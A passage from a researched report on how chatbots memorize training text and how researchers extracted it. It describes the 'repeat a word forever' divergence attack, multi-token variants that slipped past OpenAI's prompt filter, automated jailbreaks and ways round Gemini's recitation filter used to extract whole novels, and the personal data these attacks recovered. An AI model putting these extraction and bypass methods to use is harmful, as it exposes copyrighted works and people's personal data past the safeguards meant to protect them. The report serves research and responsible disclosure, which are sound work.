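These rates are thousands of times lower than those of Aerni and colleagues, mainly because they measure a narrower kind of copying. Aerni and colleagues gave the models writing tasks and compared the answers with a large part of the web. OpenAI's expert looked only for particular publishers' articles, in conversations on every subject. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*), a small part of the models' training data. Even at a rate of 0.00012%, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 copies.

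The publishers dispute the sample itself. In a motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began, replaced about a tenth of the conversations selected for the sample, and left names and web addresses blacked out. OpenAI denies violating the order to preserve conversations (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). OpenAI still relied on the 24 copies in a brief of October 23, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

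The replacements alone could hardly have made common copying look rare. Even if copying had occurred in the missing tenth at ten times the rate in the rest, the overall rate would have been slightly less than double. The effect of the earlier deletions is harder to assess because nobody can examine the deleted conversations. Blacked-out names could also hide copies by breaking a long match into shorter ones. The sample covers only the consumer version of ChatGPT, so it does not measure how often copying occurs in other companies' products built on OpenAI's models.

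The News Plaintiffs also say that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web. Such a shortage would matter less for measuring memorization, because text that ChatGPT copies from a page it just retrieved does not come from its weights.

OpenAI's expert also ran two experiments. In the first, he sent ordinary prompts about 710 randomly chosen works, and none of the more than 68,000 answers copied from them. This is weaker evidence than the logs, because even with no copies in 68,000 independent answers, the true rate could be as high as about 0.004%, more than 35 times the rate in the logs. In the second, he used over 9,400 prompts designed to extract text from 19 works, and obtained 2.3% of their content on average.

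The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts, including on unreleased OpenAI models and with settings that ChatGPT does not offer. OpenAI reports that they recovered text from fewer than 2.6% of the works, and on average less than 4.4% of the text of each of those. Deliberate effort thus extracted far more text than ordinary use. These results concern older models, and those at issue in the book authors' case range from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini.

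### With the filter on and off

The ChatGPT logs show only what reached users after refusal training and any filter had taken effect. They cannot show whether copying was rare because the model seldom produced copies or because a safeguard stopped them. Finding out would require sending the same ordinary requests to the same product with its filter on and off, and counting the copies each time. No such test seems to have been published for a commercial chatbot or for Copilot. Ippolito and colleagues ran GPT-Neo with and without MemFree, but they prompted it with passages from its own training data, which measures the model's ability to copy rather than how often it copies in ordinary use.

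OpenAI may have data on how often its models copy text in ordinary use. According to the News Plaintiffs, an OpenAI witness testified about an internal effort called Project Giraffe, which created a filter that could block copyrighted text and assembled tens of millions of ChatGPT conversations for evaluations. The results are blacked out in the public court papers.

The experiment would be expensive for outsiders. At the rate in the ChatGPT logs, they would need about 2.5 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one copy, and far more to compare two rates. They could save money by using tasks that lead to more copying, such as tutorials, but would then need to know how often people request them. GitHub could run the test more easily, because Copilot already has a setting that blocks or allows matching code. The company could randomly assign the setting to consenting users,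 then search all the code they accept for copies, using a stricter method than the filter's.

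## Extraction from ChatGPT by divergence

In 2023 ChatGPT looked like an exception among large language models, because the usual tests found almost no training text in its answers. Testers who don't know what a model was trained on can prompt it with many short snippets of web text and search for its continuations online. Nasr and colleagues did this with 17 open-weight models, each of which generated a billion tokens in response to random five-token snippets from Wikipedia. Depending on the model, between 0.03% and 1.4% of the tokens were part of a run of at least 50 tokens that also appeared in public web text.

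For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model that OpenAI then used for ChatGPT, the share was 0.02%, lower than for any of the 17. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model that OpenAI had not trained for conversation, reached 0.85%. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat a snippet and continue it, it typically copied the snippet and then offered its help. Alignment, the training that turns a base model into a chatbot, seemed to have stopped the model from reproducing memorized text.

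### Leaving the conversation

Nasr and colleagues found that an endless repetitive task could undo this behaviour. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever, it did so several hundred times and then began to write unrelated text in the style of web pages. They call this change divergence. The chatbot stops repeating the word and, instead of replying conversationally, continues text as a base model would. Most of the divergent text was nonsense, but some was copied word for word from the web. The most effective words to repeat produced over 100 times as much training text as the least effective.

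### Checking the output against the web

OpenAI has not published its training data, so the researchers built a substitute. They merged four large public collections of training text, including the Pile, and removed duplicate documents, which left nine terabytes. They counted a passage as memorized if at least 50 consecutive tokens appeared verbatim in this collection.

They searched it with a suffix array, which lists every position in the collection, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. The software compares a passage with the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain it, and repeats, so about 43 comparisons are enough for nine trillion characters. The array took up 45 terabytes, and the team had to split it into 32 parts and load them into memory one at a time. Building it and running all the searches for the study took three weeks on one large machine.

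To set the minimum length, the team checked news articles written after one of the collections was complete for overlaps with it. Apart from direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe. This is a rough negative control, because a model may produce predictable text more readily than a journalist does. Some matches, such as alphabetical lists of countries, might not require memorization of any particular page. There is little doubt that others were memorized, including a bitcoin address and web addresses containing random characters. The prompt contained nothing of the kind, so ChatGPT could not have copied them from it.

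The matching system, which does the same job as a duplicate-detection filter, also misses many copies. When the researchers searched Google by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs, they found exact or nearly exact copies of 150, but only 70 were in their collection, even though it held nine terabytes of text.

### What $200 of queries recovered

Nasr and colleagues extracted more than 10,000 different passages from ChatGPT for $200. They report that the model output training text 150 times as often as in the usual test, making up about 3% of its tokens. The share was over 5% in the strongest configuration, according to the team's blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*.

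The 150-fold rise depends on a very small baseline. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the study, also reports a run of the usual test on a smaller sample of 1,000 answers, which found a share of 0.08%. Against that baseline, the rise is about 36-fold. By either figure, the usual test had badly underestimated how much training text ChatGPT could be made to output.

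The longest passage, a website's terms of service, was slightly over 4,000 characters long, and several hundred others were longer than 1,000. The model also produced paragraphs from novels, complete poems such as "The Raven", the abstract of a paper in *Nature*, and computer code. It occasionally merged two texts that often appear in similar places, such as two common software licences.

Nasr and colleagues examined 15,000 outputs for personal information, such as phone numbers, postal addresses, and names with birthdays, and checked what they found against the web collection to exclude invented details. They confirmed memorized personal information in 16.9% of the outputs. The conference version instead reports an automated search that flagged phone numbers or email addresses in 9.5% of 15,309 divergent outputs. This lower figure does not contradict the earlier one, because the search covered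 fewer kinds of information.

The team then took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted and gave ChatGPT the text leading up to the last 50 tokens of each. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly, although it had produced every one during divergence. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct completed 75%. Alignment had therefore hidden nearly all of this memorized text from a prefix-suffix test of the chatbot alone. The blog post recommends testing the base model as well as the finished product, since more than a hundred million people were using ChatGPT every week and apparently none had noticed how much training text it could release.

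### Estimating the total

About 93% of the extracted passages appeared only once in the output, which suggests that many more remained to be found. To estimate how many, the researchers used a method that Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed for similar problems, such as estimating how many species a survey has missed. Its basic formula is:

chance that the next passage is new ≈ passages seen exactly once ÷ all sightings so far

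Another 4% of the passages appeared twice and nearly all the rest appeared fewer than ten times, so by this formula roughly three-quarters or more of the next memorized passages would have been new. Repeating the calculation for larger and larger samples gave a lower bound of 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences. This count includes overlapping sequences, so a single long passage can contribute many of them.

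Nasr and colleagues consider this bound far too low. When they tried the method on GPT-Neo, with 6 billion weights, the estimate became reliable only after about 500 million extracted examples, and they had less than a thousandth as many from ChatGPT. They therefore assumed that ChatGPT's output would continue to yield new text at about the rate GPT-Neo's had. This gave hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte of training text, a widely quoted figure that depends on ChatGPT behaving like a much smaller model. There is good evidence that ChatGPT had memorized far more than the team extracted, but only weak evidence for any particular total.

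### Why repetition has this effect

An explanation has to cover two things: why the model stops following the instruction, and why memorized text sometimes comes out when it does.

Nasr and colleagues suspect that repeating a word affects the model much as a boundary between two documents does. In pretraining, developers join many documents into one long sequence, with a special marker between them, and the model learns to disregard everything before the marker. A long run of one word may likewise cause the model to ignore the conversation and begin something like a new web page. In LLaMA 7B, which also diverges, the researchers found that some internal signals for a repeated token came to resemble those for the marker that opens a text. Ordinary text did not have this effect. But LLaMA 7B did not output training text when it diverged, and outsiders cannot inspect ChatGPT's internal signals.

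In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) traced the resemblance to the mechanism behind attention sinks. A language model processes each token by taking a weighted average of information from that token and the ones before it, and these weights are called attention. An attention sink is a token that receives a disproportionate share of the attention. The first token of a text is usually one, which seems to help the model write fluently.

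Suppose a prompt consists of k tokens of instructions followed by n copies of one token. If every token received equal attention, the share left for the instructions would be:

k ÷ (k + n)

With 20 tokens of instructions and 1,000 copies, the instructions make up about 2% of the average. The other 98% comes from identical items, whose average is the same as a single item. Yona and colleagues prove that, in general, as the number of copies grows, the model's internal representation of the last copy approaches the one it would compute if that token stood alone at the start of a text. The model's first layer then marks the copies as first tokens, one or two neurons in an early layer amplify the mark, and later layers give the copies the exaggerated attention that a real first token normally gets.

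The evidence for this part is good. In four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion weights, switching off the neurons greatly reduced the abnormal signal, both for the real first token and for the copies. The researchers also wrote a small edit that fixes the output of the neuron responsible. The edit prevented divergence in the examples they give, and it changed no score on five standard benchmarks by more than two percentage points. However, they do not report how often the edit works, and repeating some words never produced an attention sink in Llama 2.

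None of this explains why models release training text. Yona and colleagues say that the mechanism "remains unclear". Their main example, from the open-weight model Pythia, is a loose paraphrase of a web page and would not pass a 50-token test. Nasr and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may have released so much memorized text because OpenAI trained it on the same data many times. They found that models trained for more passes over the same text released more of it, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many passes it used, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

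### Gemini, GPT-4 and open-weight models

The conference version raises the number of passages extracted from ChatGPT to 27,171 for the same $200. Its introduction still gives the figure as more than 10,000, and the paper does not explain the difference. It also adds a method in which the extractor fine-tunes the chatbot (trains it further), and it tests divergence on other models.

All 12 open-weight models in this test diverged, at very different rates, but they almost never output training text. The smaller Pythia model diverged 85% of the time, and an OPT model of similar size 32%. Two sizes of Pythia output training text in less than 0.05% of cases, and LLaMA 65B in less than 0.14%.

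Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also diverged, in 44% of 3,750 outputs, but only 0.35% of the tokens in those outputs came from known web text. The researchers recovered text from 23 documents for $113, or about $5 per document, which is several hundred times the cost per passage with ChatGPT. The method did not work on GPT-4.

Breitenbach and Wood (2024), who worked at Dropbox, which used OpenAI's models in its products, had reported more success with GPT-4 in *Bye Bye Bye*. They used a variant of the repetition prompt to make GPT-4 produce a long, nearly exact passage from the Book of Genesis, and could not get the same wording by asking for the verses. But the Bible is among the most reproduced texts on the web, and a few examples do not show how often the variant works.

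### Blocking a prompt and fixing the weakness

Nasr and colleagues noticed the strange behaviour on July 11, 2023, while working on something else, and realized on July 31 that the output matched public training data. They sent OpenAI a draft of their paper on August 30 and published it on November 28, after the 90 days that security researchers customarily allow for fixes.

Breitenbach and Wood report that OpenAI had by then begun to reject prompts that repeated a single token many times. In December ChatGPT was also flagging requests to repeat a word forever as a possible breach of its rules, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation*. Chakravarti (2023) got an error message from a similar request and noted in *ChatGPT will take serious offense if you ask it to repeat a word* that OpenAI's written rules did not specifically forbid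 it.

The team had warned in its blog post against relying on such measures. The post uses computer security's distinction between a vulnerability, which is a flaw in a system, and an exploit, which is a way to take advantage of that flaw. The exploit was the prompt to repeat a word. The vulnerabilities were that the model could diverge and that it had memorized training text. A filter that rejects repetitive prompts stops the exploit but leaves both vulnerabilities in place, and another exploit might look nothing like the first.

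In January 2024, Breitenbach and Wood found that OpenAI's filter let through repeated sequences of more than one token, and that these could still make GPT-3.5 diverge. In one case the model wrote out parts of the manual for an open-source program. The matching runs were 11, 43, 21 and 37 tokens long, so none met the 50-token minimum, but four runs from the same page are unlikely to be a coincidence. Breitenbach and Wood reported their results to OpenAI on January 24. OpenAI confirmed that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were vulnerable, and by January 29 it was blocking the longer sequences too.

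Nasr and colleagues had found that ChatGPT never released training text when asked to repeat a word made up of several tokens, which fits the idea that divergence requires the repeated tokens to be identical. The Dropbox results show that they don't have to be, at least when the repetition is in the prompt.

Yona and colleagues also designed inputs for Llama 2 that activate the same neurons without exact repetition. A filter that looks only for repeated words would miss these inputs, though the researchers did not measure whether they make the model release training text. Unlike a prompt filter, their edit to the model changes the mechanism that causes divergence. But it does not remove any memorized text, and the researchers acknowledge that models of this design remain susceptible to repetition.

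The conference version describes the original attack on ChatGPT as patched and the general problem of divergence as unsolved. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash could still be made to diverge, while GPT-5-mini kept repeating the word. The test did not include an attempt to extract training text. Nobody appears to have published a count of passages extracted this way from a more recent chatbot, so it is unknown whether the method would still recover a useful amount of text from current models.

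### Limits for extracting books

Divergence is a poor way to copy a book because the extractor cannot choose the text. Prompts containing "book" or "poem" sometimes produced literary text, but not from a title the extractor had chosen. The longest passage was only about 1.5% of the length of *The Great Gatsby*.

Collecting random pieces until they add up to a book would be expensive. According to the blog post, $200 bought several megabytes of training text. If that means five megabytes, a gigabyte would cost $40,000. Many pieces would be repeats, so if ChatGPT had memorized one gigabyte, covering 95% of it would take about three gigabytes of extracted text and cost about $120,000. This assumes that every passage is equally likely to appear, which is too optimistic. Nasr and colleagues generated several hundred billion tokens with GPT-Neo and recovered only about 35% of the passages that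 a prefix-suffix test had shown to be memorized.

The extractor would also have to separate the real text from the rest. About 97% of the tokens ChatGPT produced in the attack did not match the web collection, and the hand search found no copy online for 344 of the 494 outputs. An extractor who already had the book could find its passages by comparing the output with the original, but without a copy they would have unordered fragments mixed with invented prose and no sure way to tell which were genuine. The extractor has to direct a production chatbot to a particular book to obtain it, as Ahmed and colleagues later did.

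## Extracting books from production chatbots

To extract a particular book, someone has to get a model to start reproducing it and then to continue. Cooper and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 70B, but they had the weights, could use beam search and faced no safeguards. Ahmed and colleagues tried it on four production chatbots, where they could only send requests and read the output that got past each company's safeguards.

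### Thirteen well-known books and a new one

The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google and Grok 3 from xAI, mainly through the companies' APIs. Companies keep changing these services, so they did all their testing between mid-August and mid-September 2025.

They chose 13 books, mostly ones that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily. Eleven are under copyright in the United States: two *Harry Potter* novels, *1984*, *The Hobbit*, *The Catcher in the Rye*, *A Game of Thrones*, *Beloved*, *The Da Vinci Code*, *The Hunger Games*, *Catch-22* and Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War*. The other two, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, are in the public domain. Tests on these books can show that extraction is possible, but not how common it would be among books in general, most of which are far less famous.

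As a negative control, the team added Gareth Brown's novel *The Society of Unknowable Objects*. Its digital edition came out on July 31, 2025, six months after the latest training data cutoff among the four models.

### An opening, then requests to continue

In the first of two phases, the researchers gave the chatbot the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. This probe succeeded if one unbroken stretch of the answer matched at least 60% of the text that comes next in the book. Gemini and Grok complied with the plain request, but Claude and GPT-4.1 did not, so the researchers used an automated jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to do something it was trained to decline. They allowed up to 10,000 attempts per book.

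If the probe succeeded, a program repeatedly asked the chatbot to continue. The program supplied no more text from the book, so the chatbot had to work from the opening and its own earlier answers. The program stopped when the chatbot refused, the chatbot wrote something like "THE END", the service returned an error, or the program reached its request limit. The researchers then joined the answers in order and compared the result with the copy of the book in Books3.

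The probe failed on the control with all four chatbots. This matters most for the two jailbroken ones, because someone who makes thousands of attempts and keeps the best answer might get a close match by luck. The control is limited, though, because it is a single book that failed the first phase and so never went through the second. The evidence that the chatbots had memorized the other books therefore comes mainly from the length of the matches, since a model that has seen only the first words of a novel can't guess the next thousand.

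*The Duchess War* also failed with every chatbot, so the second phase covered 12 books.

### Measuring near-verbatim recall

Llama 3.1 70B reproduced *Harry Potter* so exactly that simple matching software could score the copy. The chatbots' outputs were less exact, often following a book for a while, then drifting into invented text and sometimes returning to the book. Over tens of thousands of words, two texts on the same subject share many short phrases by chance, and a simple count of matching phrases would include these.

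Ahmed and colleagues therefore counted only long stretches of nearly exact text:

near-verbatim recall = words in long matching blocks ÷ words in the book

Suppose a story has 1,000 words, and a chatbot's version shares five runs of words with it, in the same order. They are 60, 30, 45, 80 and 12 words long. A single changed word separates the first two runs. Between the second and third, the story has six words where the chatbot wrote five different ones. About 40 words of unrelated text precede each of the last two. The software would score this version as follows:

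1. Find the blocks. After evening out capitals and punctuation, the same matching software finds the five runs, 227 words in all.
2. Join blocks separated by no more than two words in either text, if the two gaps differ in length by no more than one word. The first two runs become a block of 90 words.
3. Discard blocks of fewer than 20 words. The 12-word run goes.
4. Join the remaining blocks across gaps of up to ten words, if the gaps differ in length by no more than three. The blocks of 90 and 45 words become one of 135.
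5. Discard blocks of fewer than 100 words. The 80-word run goes.

The result is 135 words out of 1,000, or 13.5%, although 22.7% of the story's words matched. Words inside the gaps never count.

The method is deliberately strict, so its scores are more likely to understate the copying than to exaggerate it. An isolated 80-word copy adds nothing to the score, even though researchers usually accept 37 words as evidence of extraction. Text from the book that the chatbot produces in the wrong order doesn't count either.

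Near-verbatim recall measures how much of a book is in the output, regardless of what else the chatbot added. Claude reached 70.2% for *The Hobbit* with an output about 75% longer than the novel, and only 40% of that output counted as matching text. Recall is easy to misread. Futurism's *Researchers Just Found Something That Could Shake the AI Industry* describes one result as an "accuracy rate", and heise's *Autocomplete* treats the same figure as a measure of similarity between texts.

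### The first Harry Potter novel

All four chatbots reproduced thousands of words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Chatbot | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block | Cost of the second phase | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 | no |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 | no |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 | yes |

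The paper's appendix lists slightly lower recall for these runs (92.3%, 74.0%, 69.0% and 3.9%), but the differences are too small to affect any conclusion. Even GPT-4.1's 4% amounts to about 3,200 words. The longest passage Nasr and colleagues obtained from ChatGPT by divergence was slightly over 4,000 characters, or roughly 700 words.

The costs varied more than the amounts of text recovered. Gemini cost about 4 cents per thousand words recovered, Grok 14 cents, GPT-4.1 43 cents and Claude $1.58. Claude was expensive because each request included the earlier text, and Anthropic charges for input as well as output. Over the whole run, the researchers paid for 29 million tokens of input to get 118,000 tokens of output. Anthropic also seems to have added a charge for very long requests.

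The $2.44 for Gemini is the cost of one run with settings the researchers had already found to work. All their second-phase runs on this novel with Gemini cost $171.26. An extractor who had to find good settings from scratch would pay closer to that amount, but only once. The figures in the table exclude the cost of the probe, which was low even with thousands of attempts. GPT-4.1's cost is an estimate from token counts because OpenAI's billing system wasn't working.

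### The other eleven books

Gemini and Grok recovered far less of every other book than of the first *Harry Potter* novel. The table gives near-verbatim recall for the remaining books:

| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | 97.5% | 9.4% | 14.8% | not run |
| *1984* | 95.5% | 5.9% | 9.6% | 3.6% |
| *Frankenstein* | 94.3% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
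| *The Hobbit* | 70.2% | 5.2% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 35.6% | none | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 32.6% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 10.1% | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 5.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | under 0.1% |
| *Beloved* | 2.0% | 0.4% | none | 0.1% |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 0.8% | none | none | probe failed |
| *Catch-22* | 0.1% | 0.1% | none | probe failed |

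Of the 45 runs across all 12 books, 34 recovered less than 10% of the book. Claude reproduced at least 94% of four books, two of them under copyright (*1984* and the first *Harry Potter*). The second phase for all four cost about $328. None was a perfect copy; the output for *The Great Gatsby*, for example, repeats many passages over about 20 pages.

A small percentage of a long book can still be a lot of text. The 5.6% of *A Game of Thrones* extracted from Claude is 16,501 words, about a third of the length of *The Great Gatsby*. More expensive runs did not always recover more text. The most expensive run, on *Beloved* with Claude, cost $189 and recovered fewer than 2,000 words. Grok's run on *The Hunger Games* cost $168 and recovered 2,344 words.

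In many low-scoring runs, the chatbot began with real text from the first chapter and then departed from it. After that, each answer built on invented text, and nothing brought the chatbot back to the book. Llama 3.1 70B could complete most passages of *Beloved*, but only when given hundreds of tokens of the real text first. Someone who supplies only the opening words can't keep correcting the context with real text. The procedure therefore works best on books that a model can recite almost without error, and it may recover very little of a book that the model has memorized in large pieces.

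The invented text often kept the book's characters and plot. For example, GPT-4.1 retold the knight Ser Waymar's fight with the pale creatures in the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, keeping the people and events but changing the sentences. Ahmed and colleagues did not count this as extraction, but they note that it may still interest copyright lawyers because the law protects more than exact wording. An extractor who doesn't own the book would have trouble telling these passages from the real ones, since both look equally plausible.

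### What the safeguards stopped

The safeguards acted at different points and differed between the chatbots. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused the opening request. The jailbreak overcame these refusals for most books, but the number of attempts varied. Getting the best match for the first *Harry Potter* novel took 258 attempts with Claude and 5,179 with GPT-4.1. For *1984*, it took 6 with Claude and 183 with GPT-4.1. But both chatbots complied within about 25 attempts for *The Hobbit* and within 6 for *The Great Gatsby*. GPT-4.1 never passed the probe for *The Da Vinci Code*, *Catch-22* or *The Duchess War*.

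During the second phase, GPT-4.1 was the only chatbot whose refusals consistently limited the copying. In each of its successful runs, it stopped by the end of the first chapter. Grok refused once, at the 24th request to continue *1984*, and offered to go on with the story "in a way that respects the source material". By then it had produced 9.6% of the novel. Claude refused in some of the early trials but in none of the final runs.

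Gemini never refused, but its recitation filter interrupted the early trials. After several answers, the service returned an empty reply with a link to Google's documentation on recitation. The researchers found ways around several safeguards, including Gemini's filter, though empty replies still appeared occasionally.

A filter like Microsoft's, with its 200-character limit for news, would easily flag a long extract from *Harry Potter* if its index contained the novel. Yet the researchers could often send hundreds of requests without being stopped. An outsider can't tell whether a company left the book out of its filter's index, didn't apply the filter to this service, or applied it but missed the match.

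The programming interfaces may have been better protected than the apps that most people use. In an early trial, the team extracted the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby* from the ChatGPT app, which they could not reliably do through OpenAI's programming interface. The procedure also worked in Anthropic's app. These trials were informal and aren't included in the results above, so they show only that the figures for the programming interfaces may not be an upper limit.

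### What a refusal leaves unknown

GPT-4.1's score of 4.0% for *Harry Potter* does not show that it had memorized little of the novel. The chatbot was still producing text from the book when it wrote that the first chapter had ended and refused to continue, which ended the run.

The researchers therefore restarted at the beginning of each chapter, using its first sentence as the opening. They also allowed for GPT-4.1 sometimes refusing a request and later complying with the same one. These runs recovered more text than the single attempt from the start of the book, so the weights already contained some of the text that attempt had missed. The runs also took more effort and used more of the book's text in the prompts, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

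GPT-4.1 did not refuse to write, but it retold *A Game of Thrones* in its own words instead of reproducing the original. This is some evidence that it had not memorized the passage well enough to recite it from that starting point. It is weak evidence about the rest of the book, because the model might have reproduced another chapter.

### Why the scores do not rank the companies

Ahmed and colleagues warn against using the tables to rank the chatbots. The tables mostly report one run per chatbot and book, usually the one that recovered the most text. The researchers also used different settings for each chatbot, chosen in early trials to make extraction work. They allowed more requests in Claude's runs than in the others, and even more for *The Hobbit* because Claude kept producing text. They didn't jailbreak Gemini or Grok, and doing so might have changed those chatbots' results. Claude's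 high scores therefore don't show that it memorized more than its competitors, and GPT-4.1's low scores don't show that it was the best protected overall.

The researchers tried nine combinations of settings for Gemini on each book, and the amount of text recovered varied considerably with the settings. For the main results, they used the combination that worked best on the first *Harry Potter* novel. It was not the best for all the others, so *Harry Potter* has an advantage over the other books in Gemini's column.

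None of this weakens the central result, because one clear success is enough to establish it. One chatbot reproduced almost all of two copyrighted novels with its safeguards running, and two other chatbots began copying one of those novels without a jailbreak. Tests on 13 mostly famous titles can't show how often the procedure would succeed on a randomly chosen book.

### The companies' responses

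The team notified the companies soon after the tests and waited 90 days before publishing in January 2026. The companies said little in public. None of the AI companies discussed in Reisner's article for *The Atlantic* agreed to an interview, according to its Slovenian translation, *Kriza pomnjenja umetne inteligence*.

In 2023, according to Futurism, OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that its "models do not store copies of the information that they learn from", and Google said that no copy of the training data was present in the model itself. Reisner reports similar statements from Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. These statements predate the study, but they are hard to reconcile with a chatbot that can write out *1984* from its opening words. The companies could answer that weights hold statistical relationships between tokens, not a file with the text of the book. That is an accurate description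 of the format, but the model can still output the text.

OpenAI has also made a narrower argument in the *New York Times* case, where it called word-for-word copying a rare bug that the newspaper had brought out with misleading prompts. heise concludes that the new study contradicts this, though it does so only in part. The study shows that copying can be extensive and, for some books, repeatable, which is more than an occasional glitch. But Ahmed and colleagues set out to extract books they expected the models to have memorized, so their results don't show how rarely copying happens to people who aren't trying to extract text.

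Microsoft told a New York court that its assistant Copilot rarely copies books (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books*). Like OpenAI's search of ChatGPT conversations, this claim concerns how often copying happens in ordinary use.

At least one court has rejected the claim that models store nothing. GEMA, a German organization that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had reproduced song lyrics almost exactly. The court found that the model must have memorized them, according to heise. The question is still open in the United States. The Atlantic's *AI’s Memorization Crisis* (2026) reports that Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who has represented Meta and Anthropic in copyright suits, was unsure whether a model contains a copy of a book or only instructions for making one on request.

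Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect US courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They consider this unsatisfying as policy but the most likely outcome under current law. On this view, it could matter that Gemini produced *Harry Potter* after a plain request, while GPT-4.1 produced only fragments after thousands of attempts. The same model could also contain a copy of one book but not of another.

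### Tests since 2025

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of this test on newer chatbots. The nearest follow-up, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), used Gemini 2.5 Pro again, along with OpenAI's older GPT-4o and the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1. It reports that all three refuse to produce long excerpts from copyrighted books when asked directly. Gemini complied readily in 2025, but that test asked it to continue a book's opening rather than produce an excerpt, which may explain the difference. Google may also have changed the service in the meantime.

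In the study's main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned these models by training them further on novels, partly through services that OpenAI and Google sell. They then tested the models on 81 books that were not in the new training material. Any text the models recited from those books had to come from their original training. The highest scores suggested that a model could reproduce 85% to 90% of a book.

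Cooper, who also worked on the 2025 chatbot study, considers those scores invalid. They come from the measure Cooper criticized for its five-word matches and revealing prompts. The researchers also collected 100 answers for each excerpt, so common phrases had many chances to match in about 100 times as much text as the book contains. If a matching phrase occurred six times in the book, all six places counted as memorized. The researchers used no negative control and did not report what the experiments cost.

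In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, the fine-tuned models also reproduced hundreds of consecutive words verbatim from some books, which Cooper accepts as genuine extraction. Cooper also thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal large amounts of undiscovered memorized text in leading models. The paper therefore provides good evidence that fine-tuning can release long passages that a chatbot would normally refuse to recite, but it doesn't reliably estimate how much of a book fine-tuning releases. Its percentages can't be compared with near-verbatim recall, which would ignore a five-word match.

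By September 2026 Microsoft was selling a much newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra. Developers may have since removed duplicate books from the training data, strengthened refusal training or added novels to their filters. A test from 2025 cannot show whether they did, or whether larger models have memorized more books.

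## Removing text from the model instead of blocking it

Refusals and output filters act on a model that has already memorized the books. A developer can instead try to keep a book out of the weights, or remove it later, so that a filter has nothing to catch. It is hard to tell whether this has worked, because the text may only be suppressed, meaning that it is still in the weights but the model is less likely to output it. A user who asks for the passage doesn't get it in either case.

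### Telling suppression from removal

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) counts removal as successful if the model behaves like one retrained from scratch without the text. Retraining a large model just for this comparison is too expensive for most researchers, so they look for traces of the text instead. They can prompt the model with longer prefixes, check whether it still gives the true wording a higher probability than similar text it never saw, or train it a little further and see whether the passage comes back.

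Tests of whether text has been removed from a model can give different results. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), researchers edited a model so that it no longer completed a secret string. One step of further training on the secret raised its probability above 90% again, while fifty steps on other text from the same field left it below 0.3%. A probe, a small program trained to read a model's internal signals, still detected the secret perfectly after the edit, so the edit had only suppressed it.

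The probe is better evidence here than the fast relearning. Edits to other parts of the network took two or three steps to reverse, but the unedited model also needed two. Any model quickly learns a short string it is trained on, so fast relearning proves little without a comparison model that never had the string.

Some training methods suppress text from the start. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 8 billion weights on 83 billion tokens, including excerpts from public-domain books repeated up to 128 times. They scored 500-token continuations with Rouge-L, the share of the original's tokens that appear in the output in the same order. The largest model scored 0.965 on excerpts repeated 128 times, compared with about 0.18 for unrelated texts.

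The researchers then trained new models with unrelated text in place of each excerpt's first 4,000 tokens. The score for the rest of the excerpt fell to 0.18, and longer prefixes did not raise it. Much of the wording was still in the weights, even though the text was gone by the usual tests. The largest model still gave the true next token a typical probability of 28%, compared with 1% for excerpts it had seen only once.

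### Leaving the book out

A model can't memorize text that never enters its training data. The developers of Apertus, a pair of Swiss open-weight models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, removed all data from websites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, including copies collected before the sites objected, according to *Apertus* (2025). Leaving out books also removes long, well-written text, which is what Meta wanted them for.

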